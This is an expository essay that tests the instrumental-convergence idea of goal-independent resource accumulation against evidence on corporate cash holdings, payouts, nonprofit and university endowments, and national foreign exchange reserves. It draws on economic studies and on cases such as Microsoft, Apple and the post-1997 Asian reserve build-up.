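Managers may want their company to hold more cash than shareholders would like, because a reserve protects managers' jobs and lets them pursue projects that outside investors would refuse to fund. If managers keep money that shareholders could use better elsewhere, they are accumulating it at the shareholders' expense, which fits the instrumental convergence prediction that agents take resources from others. Economists call the resulting loss an agency cost.

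The evidence that companies hold cash because managers' interests conflict with shareholders' is mixed. Opler and colleagues found that companies with legal defenses against takeovers held no more cash than others. Cash holdings rose with the managers' stake until it reached 5 percent of the company, then leveled off. This could mean that managers with more at stake become more cautious. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders had raised cash holdings since 1980.

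However, Graham and Leary cite a 2013 study by Huasheng Gao, Jarrad Harford and Kai Li, in which private companies held about half as much cash as public ones. Private companies usually find it harder to raise money, so precaution alone should lead them to hold more. Their owners tend to supervise managers more closely, which may be why the companies hold less.

Among comparisons of companies, this comes closest to varying the goal. Size and risk predict cash holdings more reliably than the available signs of whose interests managers serve, which is mild evidence that accumulation doesn't depend on goals. But Opler and colleagues could explain only about 22 percent of the differences in cash holdings with their main list of company characteristics, and they did not compare companies by stated purpose. Differences in aims could account for some of the remainder.

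Companies can also use cash against competitors. Opler and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Jonathan Baskin, who argued that companies use liquid assets to show they are ready to retaliate if a rival enters their market, and to seize new opportunities first. A newcomer may stay away from a company that could survive a long price war. This matches Omohundro's point that early resources keep rivals from claiming more. But Baskin's argument doesn't show that companies take resources from weaker ones whenever doing so is profitable, because the threat may be purely defensive.

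A cash reserve can also attract takeover bids. The buyer gets the company's cash and can use it to help pay for the purchase. Managers who accumulate cash to stay independent may therefore make their company a more tempting target, and more so as the reserve grows.

### Berkshire Hathaway and AI data centers

Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance and investment group that Warren Buffett built, had one of the largest cash piles of any company in 2025. Its cash and Treasury bills grew from about $334 billion at the end of 2024 to about $380 billion at the end of September 2025. As an insurer, it needs cash to pay claims after a disaster. But Buffett had earlier promised shareholders a minimum reserve of only $30 billion, so the precautions he described account for less than a tenth of the total.

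Buffett has also told shareholders that he would always rather own good businesses than cash. By that account, Berkshire was holding most of its cash until it found something worth buying at a reasonable price. This fits the convergence thesis, since Berkshire didn't yet know what it would buy. Waiting was also fairly cheap, because Treasury bills paid about 4 percent for much of 2025. If Berkshire spends the money when prices fall, the cash will have been a means of buying businesses. If it kept adding to its cash through a long run of good opportunities, that explanation would be hard to believe.

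In 2025, large technology companies spent cash on AI data centers. Meta had about $78 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2024 and about $44 billion nine months later. It expected to spend at least $70 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on servers and data centers, and it sold $30 billion of bonds that October.

Meta was running down its reserves to buy servers, a more versatile kind of productive capital than a bakery's oven. It could use them to choose advertisements, train AI models or serve other companies. But servers make a poor reserve because they lose value quickly as better chips appear, and they would be hardest to sell in a slump in demand for AI, when Meta would most need the money.

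A company that sells $30 billion of bonds and spends the proceeds on servers controls more resources than before, but it has no more net wealth and is less able to survive a bad year. It is still acquiring resources in Omohundro's broader sense, but it is no longer building a reserve. Any servers built years ahead of demand, rather than to meet a current need, are a stockpile, though one less flexible than cash.

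## What makes companies pay their cash out

Companies return cash to shareholders by paying dividends or buying back their own shares. Large payouts are now common. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, companies that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate the stock market by value. Managers often have reasons to keep the money, so it matters who or what makes them pay it out.

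### Jensen's argument

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) argues that managers gain from running a larger company even when its owners don't. The managers control more resources, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies also tend to reward middle managers with promotions, and they need to grow to create the new posts. Paying out cash leaves managers with less to control, and they may later have to ask investors for money and explain what it is for.

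The conflict is sharpest over *free cash flow*, the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least as much as investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company brings in $100 million a year and has $40 million of such projects to fund, so its free cash flow is $60 million. If shareholders can earn 10 percent elsewhere and managers put the $60 million into projects that earn 5 percent forever, those projects are worth only $30 million to shareholders. Managers who care about the company's size may fund them anyway.

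Jensen cites a 1984 study of 12 large American companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were maximizing "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes" rather than the value of the company. That purchasing power included credit as well as cash. The sample is small, but the finding is close to what Omohundro would expect, since the managers wanted general-purpose resources for plans they hadn't necessarily made yet.

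Managers can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but they can cut it later. Debt is more binding, because lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. The company in the example could borrow $500 million at 10 percent and hand the money to shareholders at once. Interest would take $50 million a year, leaving managers only $10 million to spend as they like. Heavy debt can also bankrupt a sound company, so Jensen doesn't recommend unlimited borrowing. He thinks debt does little for fast-growing companies, which have to raise money from investors regularly anyway.

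A takeover can also force cash out. If managers are wasting money, a buyer can profit by acquiring the company and stopping the waste, and the threat of this may be enough to change what managers do.

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. But oil consumption had fallen and the industry had too much capacity. The companies kept exploring, although the estimates Jensen cites suggest that each dollar they spent produced future cash worth 90 cents at best. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Exxon, for example, bought a maker of office equipment.

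Takeover threats then pushed Phillips and Unocal to shrink, and Arco did so voluntarily. The three companies bought back 25 to 53 percent of their shares and cut exploration spending. Their shareholders gained 20 to 35 percent.

Jensen also points to how share prices respond when companies change their financing. When companies issued debt in exchange for their common shares, the share price rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days. When they issued shares in exchange for debt, it fell by 9.9 percent. Investors may have been pleased that managers would have less cash to waste. They may also have thought that only confident managers take on more debt, or welcomed the tax savings from interest payments.

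### Do cash-rich companies make bad purchases?

Jensen wrote mainly about yearly flows of cash. In 1999 Jarrad Harford extended the argument to cash reserves, using 487 acquisitions made between 1977 and 1993. Companies with excess cash were more likely to buy other companies, and investors responded worse to their purchases. Harford concluded that cash-rich companies were destroying value.

*Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, by Lie and Liu, repeated the test on 2,785 deals from 1985 to 2015 and separated them by how the buyer paid. The table shows how the buyer's share price moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. The last column shows how much worse the response was when the buyer held an extra 10 percent of its assets in cash.

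| Buyer paid with | Deals | Average change in share price | Difference for buyers with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 980 | +1.0% | −0.04 points |
| Shares | 1,229 | −2.8% | −0.61 points |
| Both | 576 | −2.1% | −0.41 points |

Only the difference for deals paid in shares is statistically significant. The harm thus appears when managers keep their cash and pay with shares. If spare cash tempted them into bad purchases, it should appear when they spend the cash. Lie and Liu think investors take the choice to pay with shares despite having cash as a sign that the managers consider their own shares overpriced.

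They also found no evidence that cash-rich companies made more acquisitions, and operating performance improved more afterward for buyers with more cash. Other researchers, using a large international sample, found that cash-rich companies do buy more, but cash may let a company make good purchases it couldn't otherwise fund. Acquisitions therefore provide weaker support for Jensen's argument than Harford's result suggested.

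### What a dollar is worth inside a company

If shareholders expect managers to waste part of a company's cash, each extra dollar it holds should raise its market value by less than a dollar. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2004), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, tested this using data on 1,958 US companies from 1990 to 2003. They used several measures of how well shareholders could control managers, and for each one compared the top third of companies with the bottom third.

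One measure of governance was the number of legal defenses a company had against takeovers. Investors valued an extra dollar of cash at $0.38 in companies with many defenses and $1.54 in companies with few. Another measure was the share owned by large institutional investors, who have reason to watch managers closely. An extra dollar was worth $0.87 where these investors held little and $1.23 where they held a lot. In the published version, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) put the value at between $0.42 and $0.88 in poorly governed companies and about twice as much in well-governed ones.

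A dollar inside a company can be worth more than a dollar if raising money from investors is expensive. But a value of $1.54 makes sense only if the company would lose about 35 cents of every dollar it raised. Raising money usually costs far less, so the exact figures are doubtful. The ranking is more believable because several methods produced it.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith also tracked companies' excess cash, the amount beyond what their size, risk and investment prospects would predict. The median company used up almost 30 percent of it within five years. Companies with many takeover defenses used up more than half, while companies with few defenses held on to theirs. When poorly governed companies drew down their excess cash, their return on assets later fell.

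Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008), in *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, likewise found that American companies with weaker governance had smaller cash reserves. Their managers spent the money quickly on acquisitions and equipment. When they did return cash to shareholders, they preferred buybacks to higher dividends, which would have committed them to further payments.

These results make cash an unreliable measure of how much managers want resources. A manager who wants to run a bigger company has good reason to spend cash on factories and subsidiaries. Managers of a company with little cash may therefore have a strong drive, in Omohundro's sense, to acquire resources, while a large cash balance may mean that shareholders trust the managers to wait for a good opportunity.

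### Countries with weaker shareholder rights

Outside the United States, companies with poor governance seem to hold more cash. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2010) scored between 1,655 and 1,875 companies in 46 countries on 64 aspects of governance in 2007, and found that the worse-governed ones held significantly more cash. Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes (2003) compared more than 11,000 companies in 45 countries, and found that companies held up to twice as much cash where the law protected shareholders poorly.

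Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes found that the link between weak shareholder rights and large cash holdings became stronger when they allowed for how developed each country's financial markets were. Countries with weak shareholder rights often have undeveloped markets too, so companies there may need larger reserves as a precaution. Kalcheva and Lins (2003), in *International evidence on cash holdings*, looked at company values in 31 countries. Where shareholders had little legal protection, companies were worth less if managers who were firmly in control held a lot of cash, and worth more if those managers paid dividends.

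One possible reason for the difference is that a large cash pile is risky for American managers, because it attracts hostile buyers and investors who demand a payout. Managers who want to keep control of the cash may do better to spend it. Managers can keep the cash unspent where outsiders have little power.

### Microsoft and Apple

In July 2004 Microsoft had more than $60 billion in cash. Relative to its sales, it had more excess cash than almost 95 percent of the companies in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample. Investors had wanted the money for years, but Microsoft had said it needed a reserve until it resolved most of the lawsuits against it. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Big Dividend, Buyback Announced* (2004), the cash was far more than the company needed for fines and settlements.

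That June an appeals court upheld Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government. Three weeks later, the company announced a special dividend of $3 a share, or about $32 billion. It also planned to buy back up to $30 billion of its stock over four years and double its regular dividend, bringing the total to as much as $75 billion.

An analyst asked whether Microsoft would be comfortable with the roughly $24 billion left after the special dividend. John Connors, the chief financial officer, said this was probably a reasonable range, and that the money would be available for acquisitions, other investments and unforeseen circumstances. So Microsoft had a rough target, but most of its stated uses for the money were open-ended. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, ruled out borrowing to buy back shares, the remedy Jensen favored.

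The conflict between managers and owners was probably milder at Microsoft than at Jensen's oil companies. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, was due to receive about $3 billion of the special dividend, which implies he owned around 9 percent of the company. But Microsoft might easily have spent the money on growth. Associated Press' *Microsoft will return cash to stockholders* (2004) reported that the company had recently started merger talks with the German software maker SAP but dropped the idea as too complex.

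In 2018 Apple announced a more ambitious goal, to reduce its cash until it roughly equalled its debt. Steve Jobs had built up cash because he remembered the company's near-bankruptcy in the 1990s, according to The Next Web's *Tim Cook returned $1 trillion to shareholders*. Tim Cook, his successor as chief executive, brought back the dividend in 2012, and from 2013 the investor Carl Icahn publicly pressed for much larger buybacks. Even so, by early 2018 Apple had $285 billion in cash, or $163 billion after subtracting its debt, as AppleInsider's *Apple aims to achieve net cash balance, hints at investments and M&A* (2018) reported. Much of the cash was abroad, and a new tax law had just made it cheaper to bring home.

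Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, said the company would reduce its net cash (cash minus debt) from $163 billion to zero, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported. Apple could still keep a large reserve under this target, as long as it owed about the same amount. It never reached the target. At the end of March 2026 it had $147 billion in cash and about $85 billion in debt, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple officially abandons its ‘net cash neutral’ policy* (2026). Its net cash had fallen by about $100 billion in eight years. Apple had paid out several times that much, but its profits replaced most of the money.

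In April 2026 Apple dropped the target. On the same day Apple (2026) raised its dividend by 4 percent and authorized up to $100 billion in further buybacks, so it had hardly stopped paying shareholders. In the fiscal year that ended that September it returned about $102 billion and had free cash flow of $136 billion, according to figures in Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*. (Free cash flow here has its ordinary accounting meaning of cash left after investment, whether or not the company has further good projects.)

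An analyst quoted by The Next Web took the change as a sign that Apple wanted to make more deals. Apple has spent much less on AI data centers than its rivals. If it now has better uses for its money, keeping more of it is consistent with Jensen's argument. But managers who simply wanted a bigger company would give the same explanation.

### The Tokyo Stock Exchange's campaign

Japanese companies are known for holding a lot of cash, and in March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange began pressing them to use their capital better. It asked companies on its two main markets to assess whether they were earning more than their cost of capital, and to publish plans to improve. About half of the companies on Prime, its top market, were trading below book value, meaning investors valued them at less than the net assets in their accounts. Shareholders of a debt-free company with $100 million in the bank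 and a market value of $80 million would be better off if it paid out the cash and closed.

The exchange didn't own these companies and set no penalty for ignoring the request. In January 2024 it started publishing a list of the companies that had responded, which also let investors see which hadn't. It said it wanted lasting improvements, including more investment, not just one-time buybacks.

Japanese buybacks rose to a record in 2024. Companies' retained earnings, the profits they have kept over the years, also rose, from about ¥600 trillion in fiscal 2023 to about ¥637 trillion in fiscal 2024, according to the Ministry of Finance's annual survey. Companies may already have spent some of those earnings on factories or foreign subsidiaries, so the total doesn't measure their cash. The survey also covers many unlisted companies, which the exchange can't influence. Still, the figures suggest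 that when profits are high, companies can pay out more and keep accumulating, as Apple did.

### Where the money goes

A company is a group of agents, and those who control its cash often don't own it. In most of these cases, managers paid out more after pressure from shareholders, possible buyers or a stock exchange. Falling cash reserves are limited evidence against the prediction that agents have no stopping point, because the managers might have kept accumulating if nobody had been able to object. This fits Bostrom's caveat about agents surrounded by others of similar power.

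The shareholders who demand the money want resources too, and many keep what they get. Gates pledged his $3 billion from Microsoft to his foundation. Berkshire Hathaway sold about two-thirds of its Apple shares in 2024, while Apple was buying back its stock, and Berkshire's cash roughly doubled that year. Other shareholders spend some of the money, but rich households own a large share of the stock market and save much of their income. A payout probably reduces total accumulation by much less than the amount that leaves the company.

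Paying cash out changes who controls the resources. Microsoft's managers could have used $32 billion to buy a large competitor, but the same sum spread among millions of shareholders goes toward many unrelated purposes. A payout may also prevent waste, if the managers would have spent the money on something like Exxon's office equipment business. Both effects require owners with a right to the money, which charities and universities don't have.

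## Charities and universities that build endowments

Charities and universities have no owners who can demand dividends. American law allows a nonprofit to make a profit but forbids it to distribute that profit to the people who control it. Nonprofits also have very different purposes, from curing diseases to running zoos. They are therefore a better test than companies of whether agents accumulate resources whatever their goals.

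### Reserves across missions

Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, studied 4,546 American charities that filed accounts with the tax authorities every year from 1987 to 1996. They divided each charity's net assets by its yearly expenses, which shows roughly how many years it could run without income. The table covers eight of the study's 23 fields, and its low and high figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles in each field.

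| Field | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1.15 | 4.06 | 16.61 |
| Arts | 0.66 | 3.56 | 12.70 |
| Environment | 0.35 | 3.54 | 12.19 |
| Education | 0.91 | 2.41 | 7.46 |
| Human services | 0.20 | 1.38 | 6.23 |
| Civil rights | 0.58 | 0.94 | 4.38 |
| International affairs | 0.09 | 0.83 | 10.13 |
| Health | 0.29 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

The typical charity in every field had a reserve, even in fields such as civil rights, where the work may seem urgent. The medians for different fields differed by a factor of about six, but holdings within a field often differed by more than that. Relative to their expenses, arts organizations near the top had 19 times as much as those near the bottom. A charity's mission is therefore a poor guide to how much it holds.

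Some of the differences in reserves between fields come from circumstances. Fields with less predictable revenue had larger reserves, and revenue predictability alone accounted for 36 percent of the variation between the 23 medians. Adding access to loans and the share of spending on staff raised the figure to 43 percent. The rest could reflect missions, or something else Fisman and Hubbard didn't measure.

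These figures overstate what an ordinary charity could spend in an emergency, because net assets include buildings and the sample favors large organizations that survived the whole decade. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) counts only cash, savings and securities. By that measure, the median arts organization had 1.34 years of expenses in reserve and the median health organization had 0.24 years, or about three months.

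### More than companies hold

Nonprofits hold far larger reserves for their size than companies do. The median organization in Core and colleagues' sample had liquid reserves worth 47 percent of its other assets, about seven times the figure that Opler and colleagues found for companies. A nonprofit needs reserves more than a company does because it can't sell shares when money is short. It also has no practical way to return spare money to its donors.

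Core and colleagues tested whether the largest reserves serve a future need, using 41,752 yearly records from 8,727 organizations between 1992 and 2001. They predicted each organization's reserve from its size, field, state, access to debt and swings in revenue, and counted anything above that prediction as excess. Of the organizations that entered the top quarter for excess reserves, 62 percent were still there five years later, compared with 39 percent of companies in a similar test by Opler and colleagues.

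An organization saving for a new building should eventually spend the money. Organizations that soon left the top quarter did expand their programs and buy more property and equipment, while those that stayed showed no significant growth in either over two years.

Organizations in the top quarter also spent a smaller share of their budgets on their charitable programs, by 1.8 percentage points, and paid their chief executives about 8 percent more. Core and colleagues concluded that excess reserves are associated with agency costs, much as Jensen argued about companies' spare cash. But their prediction explained only 24 percent of the variation in reserves, so some of the "excess" may meet needs they couldn't measure. A large portfolio also takes staff to manage, which would lower the share spent on programs even in a well-run charity.

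### Why universities have endowments

An endowment is a fund that an institution invests to support its work, usually spending only part of the return. Donors often require the institution to keep the original gift forever. But Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, reports that in 1985 the average American university was free to spend about a third of its endowment. Universities could have spent this money on teaching, research or lower tuition, so he asked why they kept so much.

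The usual justification for endowments was fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin described trustees as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present," who should spend only what the endowment can provide indefinitely. Hansmann replied that future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from the poorer generation to help the richer one. He allowed that saving could still do more good overall if investments grow faster than incomes. But a university also invests in the future when it does research or trains students, and that work may earn a higher return than shares.

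Insurance is a more convincing reason. A university has few ways to raise money or cut costs in a crisis, since its buildings make poor collateral and it can't easily dismiss tenured professors. Hansmann calculated that Yale's 1986 endowment could have replaced all its federal funding for 20 years. Yet Yale hardly used its endowment this way in the 1970s, when costs rose and government support stopped growing. Its budget stayed roughly flat after inflation, while its withdrawals, minus new gifts to the endowment, averaged only 2.2 percent a year. Share prices were low for much of the decade, so it was a bad time to sell.

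An endowment may also protect a university's reputation. Graduates benefit if their university remains respected, and a long tradition is hard to rebuild once lost. But Hansmann had trouble naming a prominent private university that had disappeared through financial hardship, and suggested that good teaching and research might protect a reputation better than savings.

Independence is the motive for building endowments that has the best historical support. Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature during the 18th century, and legislators expected a say in its religious teaching. After Harvard and Yale lost their public funding in the early 19th century, they built endowments that provided more than 40 percent of their income by the 1840s. Harvard then came under the influence of the Boston businessmen who had paid for its endowment. Federal money became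 important after the Second World War, but Yale didn't build up its endowment in proportion, which it might have done if it had feared government pressure.

None of these reasons clearly implies a limit. Yale's policy was to spend 4.5 percent of its endowment each year, about what it earned after inflation, and to add new gifts to the endowment. Under such a rule, the endowment tends to keep growing. Between 1920 and 1985, net withdrawals exceeded 4.5 percent in only one year.

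### What universities do after a loss

Most universities now base their spending on an average of past endowment values, which gives them time to adjust when the endowment falls. Suppose a university spends 5 percent of a three-year average, and its endowment stays at $100 million for two years, then falls to $80 million. The average is $93.3 million, so the university would spend about $4.7 million, or 5.8 percent of what is left.

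In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2010, final version 2014), Brown, Dimmock and colleagues found that after a loss, many universities spent less from their endowments than their own rules implied. They used data from the late 1980s to 2009 on about 200 American universities that award doctorates, and compared universities of the same type in the same state and year. They knew the exact spending rule for 69 endowments. In this group, a university with a $100 million endowment and a $100 million yearly budget typically paid out about $500,000 less than its rule required after its endowment lost $10 million. Gains had no matching effect.

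An insurance fund is meant to do the opposite. Universities with larger losses also ended up with fewer tenured and tenure-track professors than similar universities. A loss equal to 10 percent of the budget was associated with a 2.9 percent reduction in these professors that year and another 6.1 percent the next, but with no detectable reduction in administrators.

Across the wider sample, the cuts in payouts came entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10 percent of their value when the current president took office. A university's need for money doesn't depend on when its president started, so this suggests that presidents don't want to be seen shrinking the endowment they inherited. However, only about 12 percent of the observations fell in that range.

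Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, disagree with Brown and colleagues. Using a different measure of shocks and more than 700 universities, they found that payouts responded equally to gains and losses. They object that Brown and colleagues measured shocks from investment returns, although a return is a shock only if it is unexpected. By that measure, a university that kept everything in a deposit paying a guaranteed 3 percent would appear to have a positive shock every year. Brown and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing each year with the university's average, but that average includes later years, whose returns the university couldn't have known at the time.

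Their sample includes many smaller institutions, so both results could be right. But the dispute is about how universities respond to unexpected gains and losses, and even a university that responds equally to both may let its endowment grow for as long as markets rise.

Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, studied what endowment growth pays for. He compared 201 private American institutions from 2003 to 2023, using differences in investment returns between colleges of similar rank. The colleges kept nearly all of their returns in the endowment. When an endowment doubled, core spending rose by 23 percent, or about $15,000 per student. The colleges became more selective and climbed in the rankings, but they didn't admit more students or a larger share from low-income families. This looks a lot like competition for status, which Bostrom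 thought explained much of human accumulation.

### Organizations that keep little or spend everything

Most colleges have no such wealth. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Endowment for a Rainy Day* reports that a third of two-year colleges, and 11 percent of public and nonprofit four-year colleges, had no endowment. Colleges with little or no endowment spent essentially all their income every year. Like Harvard and Yale, these colleges aim to educate students, so the difference probably comes from their means. They have fewer rich graduates and, like the low-income households that save almost nothing, less money left over.

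Some wealthy foundations choose to spend all their money and close. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, told his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948. Chuck Feeney's foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, finished making grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. In May 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045.

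*Endowments* (Irvin, 2007) found strong reasons both for keeping endowments and for spending them. The better choice depends largely on timing. If investments grow at a rate *r* and the good that a dollar can do shrinks at a rate *h*, a dollar invested now and spent after *t* years does *e*^((*r* − *h*)*t*) times as much good as one spent now. Delay is harmful in an epidemic, so a foundation fighting one may face an *h* larger than *r* and should then spend quickly, while *h* may not exceed *r* for a foundation that supports an orchestra. A foundation's goal can thus determine whether it should accumulate at all, which is evidence against a strong version of goal-independence.

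Founders also influence whether a foundation keeps its capital. Rosenwald, Feeney and Gates each set the deadline for spending theirs. Hansmann noted that most large American foundations chose to preserve their capital, even though their founders had left them legally free to spend it. They weren't trying to attract more donations, since they had already received their one large gift. He suspected that their managers preferred to preserve the capital.

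### Payout rules and the endowment tax

Congress has required most private foundations to pay out a minimum each year since 1969. The minimum was 6 percent at first and has been 5 percent of investment assets since 1981. A foundation that earns 5 percent above inflation can meet it forever without shrinking. Rosen and Sappington explain that the rule covers foundations that mainly make grants. Universities are exempt because they provide services themselves and have obligations such as wages.

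The law can also discourage spending. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) models universities that choose between investing in financial markets and funding their own projects. Its predictions match real endowments once it adds a 7 percent limit on yearly payouts, based on a model law for the states. The limit harms universities that value their own projects but makes little difference to those that don't.

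Congress began taxing the richest private universities in 2017, at 1.4 percent of their investment income. It was considering a top rate of 21 percent when *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) returned to the question of what endowments are for. In July 2025 Congress set rates of 1.4, 4 and 8 percent, starting in 2026, with the highest rate for universities that have more than $2 million per student.

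If an endowment earns a taxable 7 percent, the 8 percent rate takes about 0.6 percent of its value each year, compared with 0.1 percent under the old rate. The higher tax probably isn't enough to stop endowments from growing. In the summer of 2025, Yale paused hiring and Stanford laid off several hundred staff, and both cited the coming tax as one reason. They also faced cuts in federal research funding, so it is hard to say how much the tax mattered.

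Hansmann points to Tang China in 845 and England in the 16th century, where the state seized the wealth of monasteries partly because it seemed excessive for the services they provided. A reserve that protects an institution from small misfortunes can also give someone more powerful a reason to seize it.

### Missions or managers

Managers have their own reason to want a large reserve, because it makes their jobs safer. Hansmann also argued that trustees, who often come from business, may expect blame if a university fails financially but little credit if it succeeds academically. Still, he doubted that job security explained the largest endowments, because professors could expect to stay for about 20 years at most and often wanted the university to spend more.

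Poorly supervised managers don't seem to hoard, either. Fisman and Hubbard found no clear link between the size of charities' reserves and the state attorney general's powers over them. Hubbard's later paper, *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, reported that charities in states with weak oversight saved a smaller share of donations, and that their managers' pay tracked donations more closely. These charities apparently spent the money, like American companies with many takeover defenses.

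Donors may want large endowments too. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) describes a hypothetical university that tells its graduates their gifts will raise its ranking for 20 years, after which it will fade into obscurity. Few graduates would give on those terms. Muermann and Smetters (2019) argue that critics must establish what donors wanted before accusing managers of serving themselves. If donors give so that the university will last, a president who refuses to spend the endowment is doing what they wanted.

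Charities with very different missions keep modest reserves, and they tend to keep more when their income is less certain. This supports the prediction that agents will accumulate resources even when their goals differ. The largest endowments are weaker evidence, because presidents, trustees and donors often want security, prestige and permanence whatever the institution's mission. These endowments may result more from those shared goals than from different goals that require the same means.

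## Foreign exchange reserves held by states

Most states hold foreign exchange reserves, which are assets in foreign currencies, mostly government bonds and bank deposits, that a central bank can sell at short notice. Many central banks also hold gold for similar reasons. Reserves are about as general-purpose as a resource can be, because a government can use dollars to buy food, fuel or weapons, or to pay its debts. States have no shareholders to demand the money, and their governments have very different goals.

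### How reserves work

Central banks usually buy their reserves. Suppose a Thai exporter earns $1 million and wants baht, the Thai currency. The Bank of Thailand can create baht to buy the dollars, then invest the dollars in US Treasury bills. The new baht could push up prices, so the bank may sell government bonds to local investors to take the baht back out of circulation. Economists call this *sterilization*.

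Reserves are most useful in a *sudden stop*, when foreigners abruptly stop lending to a country. Companies and banks in poorer countries often borrow dollars for less than a year and expect to renew the loans. If lenders refuse, the borrowers all need dollars at once and the local currency falls, which makes dollar debts harder to repay, so companies fail and output drops. A central bank with plenty of dollars can sell them to the borrowers, and lenders who know this have less reason to panic.

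Central banks have two common rules of thumb for how much foreign exchange to hold. The older rule is to hold enough to pay for three months of imports. The newer Guidotti-Greenspan rule is to hold enough to cover all foreign debt due within a year. Each sets a target, though the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treated the second as only a starting point.

### The build-up after 1997

In 1997 foreign lenders pulled out of Thailand, and then Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. The crisis surprised most observers because these countries had grown quickly and had fairly sound public finances. South Korea nearly ran out of usable reserves that December and had to accept an IMF rescue with strict conditions. Jeanne (2007) quotes a common view at the time that countries which had watched their neighbors suffer also decided they needed large reserves.

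*The Social Cost of Foreign Exchange Reserves* (Rodrik, 2006) shows that developing countries' reserves rose from 6 to 8 percent of their GDP in the 1970s and 1980s to almost 30 percent by 2004, and from 3 or 4 months' worth of imports to 8. Rich countries' reserves stayed below 5 percent of GDP throughout. The rise began around 1990, when many developing countries were opening up to foreign capital, so the 1997 Asian crisis can't be the only cause. The rise continued long after the crisis. In East Asia, average reserves went from 14 percent of GDP in 1980 to 52 percent in 2020.

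The build-up included countries with little else in common. African countries held reserves worth about 8 months of imports in 2004, compared with close to 10 in Asia and 6 in the Americas. In a group of 18 emerging economies that included China, Egypt, Chile and Pakistan, every country's reserves were larger relative to GDP than in 1990, and all but Argentina met the Guidotti-Greenspan rule. This supports both the surplus prediction and goal-independence, with the reservation that almost every government wants to avoid a financial crisis, whatever its other goals.

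### Calculating the best reserve

*The Optimal Level of International Reserves For Emerging Market Countries* (Jeanne and Rancière, 2011) treats reserves as insurance against a sudden stop. In its main example, a country has a 10 percent chance of a sudden stop each year. If one happens, the country has to repay short-term foreign debt worth 10 percent of GDP and also loses output worth 6.5 percent of GDP. Without reserves, it would have to cut its spending by 16.5 percent of GDP.

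The country pays a premium of 11.5 cents a year for each extra dollar of reserves. A fair premium would be 10 cents, since the chance of needing the dollar is 10 percent. The other 1.5 cents is the gap between what the country pays on the long-term borrowing that finances the reserves and what the reserves earn. In a crisis, the extra dollar brings 88.5 cents after the premium.

Nine years in ten are normal, so the average cost is 0.9 × 11.5 = 10.35 cents and the average gain is 0.1 × 88.5 = 8.85 cents. The country should keep adding reserves until a dollar is worth about 1.17 times as much in a crisis as in a normal year (10.35/8.85). Jeanne and Rancière assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of spending, so spending in a crisis should be 1/√1.17, or 92.5 percent, of normal spending.

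If reserves are a fraction *R* of GDP, and we ignore growth and interest on the debt, the country can spend 1 − 0.115*R* in a normal year and 0.835 + 0.885*R* in a crisis. The best reserve satisfies

0.835 + 0.885*R* = 0.925(1 − 0.115*R*),

which gives an *R* of about 0.09. With growth and interest included, the answer is 9.1 percent of GDP. The table uses the full formula to show how it changes with the cost of reserves and the chance of a crisis.

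| Yearly chance of a sudden stop | Reserves cost nothing extra | 1.5 cents per dollar | 3 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5% of GDP | 3.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% |

Even when reserves cost nothing extra, the country stops at 16.5 percent because that covers the whole loss. It has no use for more, just like the company that knows the most it could need next year. When reserves do cost extra, the country holds less and bears part of the loss itself.

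*Sudden Stops, Productivity and the Optimal Level of International Reserves* (Mihailov and Nasir, 2022) added production and saving to the model and got an even lower figure, 7.5 percent. East Asian countries held far more than either estimate, but several had reason to hold more because the 1997 crisis cost them much more than 6.5 percent of GDP. *Are Reserves and Precautionary Lending Complement or Substitute?* (Rancière, 2010) calculated the best reserve for four of these countries, using what each had lost. The table gives all amounts as percentages of GDP.

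| Country | Output lost in 1997–98 | Best reserve, ordinary caution | Best reserve, extreme caution | Actual reserves, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 6 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| South Korea | 14 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| Thailand | 17 | 19 | 25 | 29 |
| Malaysia | 17 | 20 | 26 | 51 |

Jeanne and Rancière concluded that the model can explain reserves in many emerging economies, but that it explains Asia's only if governments expected a very costly crisis and were extremely cautious. If we assume extreme caution, the model's optimal reserves are close to what three of the four countries held, but Malaysia held nearly twice the optimal amount. The three close matches aren't strong evidence for the model, since almost any reserve looks sensible if we assume enough caution.

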